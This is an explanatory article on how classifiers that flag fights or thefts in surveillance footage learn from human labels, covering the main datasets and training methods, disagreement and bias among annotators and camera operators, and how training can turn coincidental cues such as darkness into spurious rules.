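# Spurious rules learned from human labels in classifiers that recognise behaviour in surveillance footage

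## How a behaviour classifier is built from labelled footage

A behaviour classifier is a program that judges what the people in a video are doing. Its output may be a category, such as "fighting" or "normal", or a score that rises with the likelihood of trouble. To build one, engineers usually collect footage, have people called annotators sort it into categories, and adjust a neural network until its output agrees with the annotators' labels. They rarely write the criteria by hand. Much of the research is called video anomaly detection, which means scoring each moment of a video by how likely it is to show an event worth flagging.

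Training adjusts the network to match the labels, but the network can match them by relying on something other than the behaviour. If most of the fights in the training footage took place in dark streets, a dark street predicts the label "fighting" fairly well. A rule based on such a cue is called a spurious rule, and the cue is called a shortcut.

Behaviour classifiers are already used in streets and shops. A French law of 18 August 2026 extended a trial of algorithmic video surveillance to the end of 2030. The software scans camera feeds for predefined situations, such as an intrusion or an abandoned object, and alerts a human operator (Clubic, *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations*, 2026). A senator called it useless on crowd movements and uneven on abandoned objects, while the interior minister called it indispensable (Public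 Sénat, *Loi « RIPOST »*). According to a deputy, some 2,000 to 3,000 French shops were using software that flags gestures of theft in February 2026, without legal authorisation (Boursorama, *L'Assemblée approuve les caméras algorithmiques dans les commerces contre le vol*). British councils are installing cameras that sellers market as able to detect "aggressive behaviour" (Liberty Investigates, *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras*, 2026), and one council is testing cameras that look for littering (Eichler, *Cumberland Council trials AI cameras to catch litterbugs in Carlisle*, 2026).

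### One recording, from camera to alarm

Suppose a camera above a shop door records a four-minute video, and two men fight for twenty seconds partway through. The procedure for training a classifier on such recordings, and later using it to raise alarms, comes largely from *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018). The paper introduced UCF-Crime, a dataset built for this purpose, whose videos average about four minutes.

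The first step is to choose the categories. Sultani and colleagues chose 13 kinds of incident that significantly affect public safety, including fighting, burglary, shoplifting and arson. Ten annotators trained by the researchers then searched YouTube and LiveLeak for the names of these incidents in several languages. They excluded hand-held footage, news reports, pranks, compilations and any video in which the incident was unclear. The shop-door recording therefore enters the collection only if someone uploaded it and a search for fights finds it. All four minutes get a single video-level label, "anomalous", which doesn't show when the fight starts or where in the picture it happens.

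Next, software cuts the recording into 32 equal segments, here seven and a half seconds each, so the fight falls in three or four of them. It splits each segment into successive 16-frame clips, each about half a second long, and feeds them to a pretrained video model, a network that has already learned to recognise actions in other footage. Sultani and colleagues used a model called C3D, which turns each clip into 4,096 numbers, its features, and they averaged these over each segment. Li and Xiao (2026) use a similar method in *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*. They still cut their videos into 16-frame clips, and their pretrained model, I3D, learned from Kinetics-400, a large set of YouTube clips.

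From this point on, the classifier learns only from the features, without access to the pixels. The features describe appearance as well as motion, so they can include the street and the lighting along with the punches. They also carry over whatever the pretrained model learned from its own annotators.

The part that learns from the new labels is small. In the 2018 version, it has three layers of 512, 32 and 1 units. It gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the system raises an alarm when a segment scores above it.

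### Three ways to train the scorer

The most direct way is to train on clips so short that one label fits the whole clip. If *y* is the annotator's label (1 for fighting, 0 for normal) and *s* the model's score, a common measure of error is

$$-\,[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,]$$

For a clip labelled "fighting", a score of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. Training changes the network's weights in whatever direction reduces the total error.

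Labelled clips are hard to get. Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi (2025) point out in *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* that incidents are rare, that marking them frame by frame is slow, and that the same punch is violence in the street but sport in a boxing gym. Applying a video's label to every part of it doesn't solve the problem. Sultani and colleagues trained an ordinary two-class classifier this way, and it did no better than chance, which they attributed to the incident filling so little of each recording.

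Multiple-instance learning is their way round this. It works from video-level labels and leaves the model itself to pick the segments that justify them. Training assumes that an anomalous video contains at least one anomalous segment and that a normal video contains none. It then asks for one thing, that the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video should outscore the highest-scoring segment of a normal one:

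$$\max_i f(V_a^i) > \max_i f(V_n^i)$$

Here *f* is the score, and the two *V*s stand for the *i*-th segment of the anomalous and of the normal video. As a quantity for training to push down, the same demand reads

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \max_i f(V_a^i) + \max_i f(V_n^i)\bigr)$$

Say the top segment of the shop-door recording scores 0.6 and the top segment of some normal video scores 0.3. The loss is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7, and training responds by raising the 0.6 and lowering the 0.3. Sultani and colleagues add two terms with very small weights,

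$$\lambda_1 \sum_i \bigl(f(V_a^i) - f(V_a^{i+1})\bigr)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i f(V_a^i)$$

The left-hand term penalises jumps in score between neighbouring segments, and the right-hand term penalises high scores spread over many segments, because real incidents tend to be brief.

The loss doesn't depend on whether the top-scoring segment shows the fight. It is the same if the highest score falls on the fifth segment, where the street is dark and the fight hasn't started. The normal videos provide a partial safeguard. If they also include dark streets, a model that scores darkness highly will give a normal segment a high score, and training will lower that score. This safeguard therefore depends heavily on which normal videos the annotators collected.

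Later methods still use a label that covers the entire recording, but they no longer rely on a single segment. Some average the top few scores, and Li and Xiao weight each segment by its similarity to a summary of the whole video.

A third family of methods trains only on normal footage. In *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017) train a network to predict the next frame of ordinary video from the previous four. They then compare its predictions with the actual frames of new footage and treat a large difference as a sign of something abnormal. If the training footage showed only pedestrians on a walkway, pedestrians in the predicted frames are sharp, while a cyclist or a fight is blurred.

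A model trained only on normal footage doesn't need anyone to label fights, but someone still decides which footage counts as normal, and that decision acts as a label. Sultani and colleagues object that nobody can collect every kind of normal behaviour. They report that one normal-only model flagged 27.2% of the normal test footage at a threshold of 0.5, against 1.9% for their own model. Another normal-only model in the same test flagged only 3.1%, which weakens the comparison, although that model also treated many of the incidents as normal.

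### Where the footage comes from

Six datasets recur in research on these problems, and they differ a good deal in how the labels came about.

UCF-Crime contains 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours, and half of the videos are normal. Several annotators marked the start and end of each incident only in the test videos, and Sultani and colleagues averaged their answers. XD-Violence contains 4,754 videos totalling 217 hours, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) collected from films and YouTube for *Not only Look, but also Listen*. They chose six categories of physical violence, including car accidents and explosions, and averaged the annotators' timings for the test videos in the same way.

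ShanghaiTech comes from 13 cameras around one university campus. It has 330 training videos and 107 test videos with 130 abnormal events, labelled down to the pixel according to *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024). Most of the events involve people, so *Learning Regularity in Skeleton Trajectories for Anomaly Detection in Videos* (2019) had to exclude only six test videos to get a human-only subset. The dataset treats cycling and driving as anomalies, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic (*Advancing Video Anomaly Detection*, 2024). Their own dataset, MSAD, has 720 videos from about 500 camera views in 14 kinds of place, such as shops, trains and warehouses. They downloaded the footage from YouTube, Itemfix and Bilibili, and they provide video-level labels for training and frame-level labels for testing.

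The other two datasets cover everyday actions and are included because pretrained models and many tests of shortcuts depend on them. Kinetics began as 306,245 ten-second YouTube clips of 400 actions, and *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019) describes its growth to 700 actions and about 650,000 clips. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) asked paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether they could see a person performing the action, and kept a clip once three of at most five workers had said yes. Classifiers trained on still images had already selected the moments the workers judged, so a clip was more likely to be selected if a single frame of it looked like the action.

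Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016) chose the labels for *NTU RGB+D* before filming the behaviour, rather than afterwards. They asked 40 people to perform 60 actions indoors, including punching and kicking, in front of three Kinect cameras, which also recorded depth and the positions of 25 body joints. This produced 56,880 samples. The enlarged version, *NTU RGB+D 120* (2019), has 106 performers from 15 countries and 32 set-ups that vary the location and background.

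### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 segments of new footage, 20 of which contain a fight, and a classifier with a fixed threshold:

| | Fight | No fight |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 950 |

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 segments of footage, 20 of which show fights. It flags 15 of the fights and 30 normal segments, so it raises 30 false alarms and misses 5 fights. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 15 of 45, or 33%. Recall is the share of fights that the classifier catches, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal segments that it flags, 30 of 980, or about 3%. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Precision also depends on how rare fights are. If only 2 of the 1,000 segments showed fights, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, only about one alarm in twenty would be right.

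Published false alarm rates on the normal videos of UCF-Crime have fallen from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.54% for Li and Xiao. If that rate held in live use, a camera would still wrongly flag nearly eight minutes of footage a day, or 13 hours across a hundred cameras.

Researchers mostly compare models by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If the anomalous frames score 0.9 and 0.4 and the normal frames score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the anomalous frame scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5. On UCF-Crime, Sultani and colleagues reached an AUC of 75.4%, and Li and Xiao reached 87.2%.

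These figures are pooled, so the two frames being compared may come from anywhere in the test set. A model can correctly rank a frame from a night-time robbery in a petrol station above a frame from a sunny car park using the lighting alone. Two related but stricter measures address this problem. Within-video AUC takes both frames from the same recording, and bias-AUC measures how far the scores separate two kinds of entirely normal footage.

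### What makes a rule spurious

A spurious rule is a learned rule that fits the training labels by relying on a cue other than the behaviour, and fails when one occurs without the other. For example, a classifier that treats a dark street as evidence of fighting raises a false alarm when a dark street is quiet and misses men fighting in a bright station hall.

Random label error is a different thing. An annotator who clicks "normal" by mistake on one fight in fifty leaves errors scattered over all sorts of footage, and no cue in the picture predicts them. A spurious rule does not need a single wrong label. Every fight in the dark streets can be a real fight, correctly labelled. (Annotators also disagree in earnest about what a fight is, and disagreement of that kind need not be random.)

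A spurious rule also differs from plain lack of skill. A classifier that cannot tell a punch from a handshake does badly on the ordinary test set, in bright and dark places alike. A classifier that has learned a spurious rule can still score well, because test videos usually come from the same searches as the training videos and share their coincidences. The two can be told apart by changing the cue, keeping the behaviour the same, and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

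A single failure seldom shows whether a model has learned a spurious rule or just lacks skill. Sultani and colleagues show their model missing a burglar who climbs through an office window at night, which they attribute to the darkness. That is probably a lack of skill, since there was little to see. In another video, the model raises false alarms when people suddenly gather in a street to watch a relay race. From that video alone, we can't tell whether the model had learned to treat a gathering crowd as a sign of trouble or was just poor at interpreting crowds.

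Kay and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked the Kinetics dataset for bias. Their classifier misclassified many videos of crying when the person crying was not a baby, which looks very much like a spurious rule. It also recognised adults wrestling in a ring better than children wrestling at home, but the researchers could not tell whether age or the scene was responsible. Imbalanced data does not always cause such errors. Most of the poker players in the dataset are men, yet the classifier correctly classified every video of women playing poker.

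Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this problem when they collected XD-Violence. They gathered large numbers of non-violent videos with the same backgrounds as the violent ones, so that a model could not rely on the background. But non-violent films contributed only non-violent videos to the dataset, so the look of such a film still predicts its label.

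## What annotators' labels record

A label records what an annotator concluded from a video, which captures only part of what happened. Surveillance footage is often silent, shows the scene from one corner, and starts and stops where someone cut it. The annotator works from a list of category names, perhaps with a short definition of each, and often has no more than a few minutes per video.

Labelling errors have four sources. The footage may not show the deciding fact, such as who owns a bag. The category may be so vague that two careful people apply it differently. The incident may have no clear beginning or end. Annotators may also fill in what the footage doesn't show with what they expect of that kind of person in that kind of place. Unlike accidental clicks, these errors can be more common in some kinds of footage than in others. When they are, visible features of the footage predict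 the errors, and a network can learn to use those features to predict the label.

### How far annotators agree

The usual check on a label is to have someone else label the same footage and count how often the two answers match. The raw percentage flatters the annotators, because most frames of a surveillance video are normal and even careless people will agree about those. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of the frames as anomalous, entirely at random. Both will mark the same 1% of frames and neither will mark 81%, so they agree on 82% without having looked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

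$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of frames on which the annotators agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators agree on 91% of frames, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. This much lower figure is appropriate because each annotator marked only 55% of the frames that the other marked. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators.

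Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, used Fleiss' kappa and Cohen's kappa to check the labels of UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD. They compiled four independent rounds of timings for the anomalous test videos in each dataset, the original round plus three more. One of the extra rounds for UCF-Crime came from another research group, and a single annotator produced each of the other extra rounds. Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 for UCF-Crime, 0.68 for XD-Violence and 0.64 for MSAD. The two rounds that agreed least had a Cohen's kappa of 0.382.

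The new annotators knew that every video contained an incident, so the figures measure disagreement about when it happened. To test whether people would see an incident at all, Liu and colleagues had different annotators sort all 950 anomalous videos in UCF-Crime into the 13 incident categories or "normal". These annotators did not know that every video came from the anomalous half of the dataset. For the videos originally labelled "stealing", "shoplifting" and "burglary", they chose "normal" in at least 30% of cases.

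### Theft depends on facts outside the picture

Liu and colleagues accept that these videos show real crimes, but nobody can tell that from the video. In one, a person puts clothes into a bag and walks out of the frame, perhaps to a till that the camera doesn't cover. In another, a group of people carry things out of a house, with no sign that they broke in. In a third, someone picks up boxes from a doorway and may well own them. The clearest example is a shop employee who takes a T-shirt away as part of the job. A shoplifter makes the same movements, and only a viewer who knows the staff can tell the two apart.

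The original annotators probably identified thefts from the words around the video. They found their footage by searching video sites for the names of incidents, so a clip of a theft reached them because an uploader, quite possibly the shopkeeper, had called it one. The label then records what the uploader knew. A network is trained on the label but not the title, and if the thief's movements match an employee's, it can fit the label only by using something else in the footage.

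The camera also affects how people judge what it does show. In experiments reported in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent*, viewers judged the body-camera wearer's actions less intentional when they watched body-camera footage than when they watched dashboard-camera footage of the same incidents, partly because the body camera shows so little of the wearer.

Violence looks like a much easier case. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, reported near-complete agreement with the XD-Violence labels. They asked two annotators, who could not see those labels, whether a security operator would need to look at each clip. Together the annotators covered 120 clips. One gave a definite answer on 97 clips and matched the violence label on 97.9% of them (kappa 0.95). The other gave a definite answer on 48 and matched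 the label on all of them. The two gave the same answer on 29 of the 30 clips they both saw.

Both also answered "unsure" to a clip of threatening stares and to one of a dead whale that bursts while people cut it open. XD-Violence files the whale clip under explosions. They disagreed only about a clip of a group of motorcyclists closing in on a car.

This doesn't contradict the kappa of 0.68 that Liu and colleagues found on the same dataset, because the two studies addressed different questions. Mokhtari and colleagues mostly measured agreement on whether a clip shows violence. Their annotators agreed less when they also marked the times of the violence. On the typical clip, the time that both annotators marked was 78% of the time that either marked. On the clip with the least agreement, it was 18%.

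The sample is small, and Mokhtari and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Most of the clips are clear-cut, most come from films and online videos instead of surveillance cameras, and one of the two annotators was an author of the study. The annotators relied on sound or speech, as well as the picture, for 86% and 94% of the clips they thought an operator should see, but the operator of a silent street camera has only the picture. The most important limitation is that XD-Violence has no category for theft, so we can't use the result to assess the labels that Liu and colleagues found weakest.

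Still, there is good reason to expect the difference, because a punch, a gunshot or a crash is visible in itself, and the viewer seldom needs to know who owns what. People can also often predict violence from what they see. Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004), in *What happens next?*, showed scenes from British street cameras to 50 professional observers and 50 people without experience. Of the 100 scenes, 18 led to a fight or vandalism, 18 closely resembled those but led to neither, and 64 were ordinary. Both groups could tell the scenes that led to trouble from the others, and gestures and body position were especially useful clues. The professionals did no better than the novices, but most of the professionals were men, and a follow-up experiment did not settle whether women are better at the task.

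A shoplifter tries to look like an ordinary customer. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (2025), a review of research on threat detection, describes a study in which both police and untrained observers were poor at judging who was hiding an object on their body and struggled to tell whether it was a firearm or a handkerchief. Spotting a hidden shirt also requires the viewer to infer an object that the picture doesn't show, though the two tasks aren't quite the same.

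(None of this makes every violent scene easy. Play fighting can look like fighting, and Mokhtari and colleagues had to tell their annotators that sport within its rules didn't count.)

### The category and the question

Some disagreement comes from the category itself. Annotators may differ, for example, on whether one man shoving another in a queue counts as fighting. A definition helps but can't settle every case, and the finished labels don't show how often such doubts arose. For *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), a study that used home-security videos, researchers hired pairs of annotators to record the type of activity, whether it was day or night, and the gender and skin tone of the person shown. In 40% of cases the two differed on at least one answer, so the researchers brought in a third person and took the majority view. The 40% covers all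 the questions together, so it doesn't show how often annotators disagreed about the activity. A classifier trained on the majority labels learns from two-to-one and unanimous decisions in the same way.

The wording of the question also matters. A researcher can ask annotators for a description ("is someone putting goods into a bag?") and then apply a rule to the answers, or ask for the judgement directly ("is someone stealing?"). Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two methods produce the same labels, though not on video.

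Researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a rule about which dogs may live in a block of flats, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or short texts, and 20 people labelled every item under each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, participants saw no rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant marked any of the three as present. In the judging condition, participants read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

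People found more violations when they were only describing. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Part of the gap could arise because a single stray yes among three questions counts as a violation. But that can't explain why participants also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they weren't shown a rule. A significant gap remained even when the researchers told the describers what the question was about, for example whether the clothes would suit an office or school, so a lack of context wasn't the full explanation either.

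The gap was usually wider for items that people found debatable. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of all meals, but for 63.3% of the meals on which at least a fifth of the describers had dissented. It is unclear why people label meals differently in the two conditions. In MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Balagopalan guessed that people are more lenient when they judge than when they describe, but the team hadn't tested this.

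Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text models on each set of labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptions found more violations than human judges did. If the same holds for surveillance footage, software that learns from labels for gestures, and whose alarms are treated as suspected thefts, will raise more alarms than people judging the thefts themselves would. This extrapolates from photographs of meals and dogs, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide there.

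### When an incident begins and ends

In the shop-door recording from the previous section, two men fight for twenty seconds. One annotator might mark only the punches, while another might start at the first shove and stop when the loser gets up from the pavement. Liu and colleagues measured how much such choices vary. For each video, they calculated the standard deviation of the times marked in the four rounds. The table gives the median of these standard deviations for each dataset, in seconds.

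| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the incident | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| End of the incident | 5.84 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Total anomalous time | 6.56 | 5.39 | 1.32 |

Annotators largely agree on when an incident starts, but disagree about whether the aftermath is part of it and whether to mark the whole event or just its most striking moments. Haste may have added to the disagreement. The new annotators spent about a minute on each video, less than the average length of the UCF-Crime test videos, so they probably skimmed some of them.

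Wani, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-VADU*, found three recurring errors in the labels of UCF-Crime and XD-Violence. Annotators had marked a cause, such as a gunshot, but not its effects, such as people collapsing. They had marked a repeated act only the first time. They had also labelled chains of cause and effect inconsistently, sometimes marking only the cause, sometimes only the effect, and sometimes neither completely. Wani and colleagues relabelled both datasets by hand, counting the cause, escalation, effect and aftermath all as anomalous. This raised the number of anomalous frames by 39.1% in UCF-Crime, from 88,263 to 122,757, and by 22.5% in XD-Violence.

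The rounds of labels that Liu and colleagues collected also suggest that the original annotators of UCF-Crime marked incidents very tightly. A model that guesses at random has a precision roughly equal to the share of frames labelled anomalous. Their random guesser scored 0.075 on the original labels, leaving out the three theft categories, and 0.135 averaged over the rounds.

The missed repeats look like plain mistakes, but whether to mark the aftermath is a choice. Someone who has to send an ambulance will want an alarm while an injured man lies on the pavement. But those frames contain no fighting, and a model that learns "fighting" from them is learning what people and streets look like afterwards. Marking the aftermath also suits the system that Wani and colleagues were proposing, which flags consequences as well as causes. Its average precision on XD-Violence, a summary of precision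 across all thresholds, rose from 65.2% on the old labels to 95.2% on the new ones, while that of an established rival, UR-DMU, rose from 81.7% to 84.5%. Wani and colleagues published scores on both sets of labels and kept all models out of the relabelling. Keeping models out guards against copying their mistakes, but it doesn't make the decision to mark the aftermath neutral between the two systems.

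Uncertain timing harms the testing of classifiers that learn from video-level labels more than their training, because those labels contain no times. Researchers use timings to score the results, and uncertainty in them can change which model ranks first. On the original UCF-Crime labels, a model called GlanceVAD had the highest AUC in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, at 0.937. When they averaged the AUC over the rounds of labels, GlanceVAD's score fell to 0.906, below two models that it had clearly outscored on the original labels.

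### Expectations about people and places

When footage is ambiguous, people rely on what they already believe. Control room operators are one example. Norris and Armstrong (1999), in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, report on 592 hours of observation in three British control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996. A researcher shadowed 25 operators and recorded 888 cases in which an operator either followed somebody for more than a minute or responded to an outside request, such as one from the police.

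Men made up 93% of the main targets, teenagers 39% and black people 31%. These figures could reflect what those people were doing, so Norris and Armstrong also recorded why the operator was watching. For 36% of the people watched, there was no obvious reason, meaning that their behaviour gave no sign of trouble and the operator didn't know them as offenders. The share was 65% for teenagers compared with 21% for people over 30, and 68% for black people compared with 35% for white people. The observers judged for themselves what counted as an obvious reason, which leaves some room for error, but hardly enough to explain such large gaps.

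Much of the operators' suspicion was based on things a camera records well. They distrusted baseball caps, hoods, tracksuit bottoms and padded coats, and were more suspicious of a hood in a car park at three in the morning. In one case, two operators watched a young black man with a bag walk into a menswear shop, and pointed a camera at the door in case he ran out with stolen goods. He worked at the shop, which the footage did not show. This is the T-shirt problem again, except that here the viewers replaced the missing information with a guess about the man.

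Expectations can also lead people to dismiss an incident. Operators and police officers watched a couple argue in the street for 25 minutes and sent nobody, even though the man hit the woman and made her stumble. Norris and Armstrong note that lesser assaults between men outside nightclubs did lead to arrests. An annotator with the same expectations might label the couple "normal" and the men "fighting", and the classifier would be trained on both labels as if they were correct.

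Norris and Armstrong argue that the suspicion was also a poor guide to crime. Teenagers were 39% of the targets but 18% of those arrested, and for black people the figures were 32% and 9%. This comparison deserves less weight than the rest, because their arrest percentages would all fit a total of only eleven people, and because an arrest depends on whom the police choose to stop.

Customers have shown similar habits. *Using Social Signals to Predict Shoplifting* (2021) cites an early experiment in which customers were more likely to report a shoplifter in "hippy" clothes than one in a suit and tie.

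*Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 trained operators from Manchester City Council's control room with 33 students. Both groups watched the same 40 one-minute clips from real street cameras and pushed a joystick further forward the more suspicious the scene looked. On average the groups found the clips equally suspicious, but the operators agreed more with one another, both in their ratings and in where they looked. Their gaze spread over 18.8% of the display, compared with 22.0% for the students.

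Howard and colleagues interpret this as "knowing what to look for". The evidence for a difference in gaze is fairly strong, but the evidence for a difference in ratings is weaker. They compared the range of the ratings, and if that means the distance from the lowest to the highest, 33 people will tend to show a wider range than 11 whatever their training. They also measured agreement rather than accuracy. Eleven colleagues from one control room could agree because they have learned the signs of trouble, or because they have picked up the same ideas about people in hoods.

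All this evidence bears on training labels only indirectly, because it concerns the operators who point the cameras rather than the annotators who label the footage. Operators can still affect what annotators label when they choose which footage to keep. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists* studied street conflicts that camera operators had recorded for it, and could not rule out that ethnic bias had influenced what the operators picked. The study had given them a list of behaviours that signal a conflict to limit this bias. Researchers who use footage from video sites can't give such a list to the people who first chose it.

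### When software proposes the labels

Because labelling is slow, many annotation tools now have a model suggest labels for people to correct. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, tested how these suggestions affect the labels people give. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled ten videos, five with suggestions and five without, and half of the volunteers began with the suggestions. Six people labelled each of the 30 videos, three with suggestions and three without.

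With the suggestions, the average time per video fell from 190 seconds to 146, and 72% of the volunteers worked faster. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured agreement by adjusted mutual information, which, like kappa, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance agreement. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 without suggestions to 0.67 with them, but agreement with the consensus of all six annotators rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

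Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the software made people more consistent without distorting their judgement, but their evidence that it didn't distort judgement is weak. Three of the six people behind each consensus had seen the software's suggestions, so if it had led those three to the same wrong answer, it would have shifted the consensus towards that answer too. Gutiérrez and colleagues themselves warn of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A consensus of people who had worked without help would be a fairer standard. The volunteers were also all Spanish and university-educated, and Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that such a group may share a view of what is normal.

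The model that made the suggestions had been trained on footage from UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, among other sources. Some volunteers said the suggestions were so good that they only had to check and submit them. If such a model relies on a shortcut and a hurried annotator approves its suggestions, the shortcut becomes part of the next dataset's labels.

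## How training turns a coincidence into a rule

The error that training reduces depends only on the label and the score, not on which part of the picture produced the score. If a network gives a clip of a night-time fight a score of 0.9, its error on that clip is about 0.1 whether the score came from the punches or the darkness.

More clips from the same source don't help, because they repeat the coincidence. A definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows why. The paper is about software that picks an algorithm for a given problem, but the definition works for any input. It splits the input into a core part (here, the behaviour) and a spurious part (here, the shortcut), and sets two conditions:

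$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in use}$$

During training, the shortcut helps to predict the label *y* even when the behaviour is already known, but it adds nothing once the network is deployed. The engineers have no footage from deployment when they train the network, so the training error can't reflect this difference.

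### Fights at night

Suppose engineers train a classifier on 500 clips of fights and 500 normal clips, and that 450 of the fights but only 50 of the normal clips were filmed at night. (All the numbers here are invented.) The rule "night means fight" is therefore right for 900 of the 1,000 clips, or 90%. The network can also learn a motion cue, such as fast arm movements between two people standing close together, which is right for 85% of the clips.

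The network can combine the two cues by adding their log-odds. A cue's log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is how often the cue is right. This gives ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20, for night and ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, for motion. Each value counts as positive when its cue points to a fight and negative when it doesn't. If the cues are independent, meaning that the motion cue is equally reliable by day and by night, the best score is the sum of the two values, converted back into a probability.

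| Clip | Night | Motion | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, fight-like motion | +2.20 | +1.73 | +3.93 | 0.98 |
| Night, calm motion | +2.20 | −1.73 | +0.46 | 0.61 |
| Day, fight-like motion | −2.20 | +1.73 | −0.46 | 0.39 |
| Day, calm motion | −2.20 | −1.73 | −3.93 | 0.02 |

The sums use unrounded values. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier's decisions match the rule "night means fight" in every row. The motion cue changes the classifier's confidence but never its decision. A daytime fight in which the motion cue works perfectly still scores 0.39, so the classifier labels it normal.

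Further training won't remove the night cue, because dropping it would nearly double the error. By the error measure from the first section, a classifier that uses only motion has an average error of 0.42, one that uses only night has 0.33, and one that uses both has 0.22.

The outcome depends on the numbers and on the assumption of independence. Suppose the motion cue is right 95% of the time by day but only 75% at night, because dark footage is hard to read. It is still right 85% of the time overall, but by day it is now worth 2.94, more than the 2.20 against it, and the daytime fight scores 0.68. The network benefits only if it learns to give motion more weight in daylight, which is a more complicated rule than either cue by itself.

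### Cues that are easier to extract

In this example, night is a more reliable cue than the behaviour, so even a statistically ideal classifier would follow it. Real networks can also follow a cue that is less reliable than the behaviour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

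Researchers generated artificial data in which every item mixed two hidden features. The core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right less often, but they made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. They then tested each trained network on 900 combinations of the two features and compared its answers with those of an ideal classifier. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it more than the ideal classifier did. With a large enough advantage in availability, networks relied on the shortcut more than on the core feature. These are the percentages from the night example with the cues swapped, which suggests that a network might follow the darkness even if motion were the better guide.

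In images, a factor smaller than 64 was enough. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on drawings of a circle and a square, each with a colour that helped predict the correct answer. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape was the less reliable guide. They suggest that this is why networks often use the background of a photograph instead of the object in front of it. In a set of bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's accuracy on birds in an unusual setting. The same bias is likely with wide-view street cameras, which show a lot of background and very small people, although these experiments used still images.

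Simplicity matters as well as size. Hermann and colleagues recount earlier experiments by Shah and colleagues (2020) and by Hermann and Lampinen (2020), which showed that networks favour features with a linear relationship to the label over features that need a more complex transformation. Darkness is one of the simplest visual features, and a network can measure it by averaging the brightness of the pixels, but to recognise a fight it has to relate the movements of two bodies over time.

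The network's design contributes to the problem. Hermann and colleagues proved, with some approximations, that very wide two-layer networks with the usual nonlinear units are biased towards the more available of two features, while purely linear ones are not. In their experiments, deeper networks were more biased. Engineers can't avoid the bias by choosing a linear network, because simpler networks can't recognise actions well.

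### Why an early lead lasts

A cue that the network learns first also slows down the learning of the others. In a simple classifier, each clip pushes a cue's weight up or down in proportion to the clip's error, the gap between its label and its score. At the start every clip scores 0.5, so every error is 0.5. In the night example, the motion cue is right in 850 clips and wrong in 150, so the net push on its weight is 700 × 0.5, or 350.

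If the network has already learned the night rule, the 900 clips that fit the rule have a gap of only 0.1, and the 100 exceptions have a gap of 0.9. The net push towards the motion cue is then 0.7 × (900 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.9), or 126, about a third of what it was. The push is weaker because the network already gets most of the fights right and has less to learn from them. This simple classifier will still reach the weights in the table eventually, but a network that has to construct the motion cue from raw features may not.

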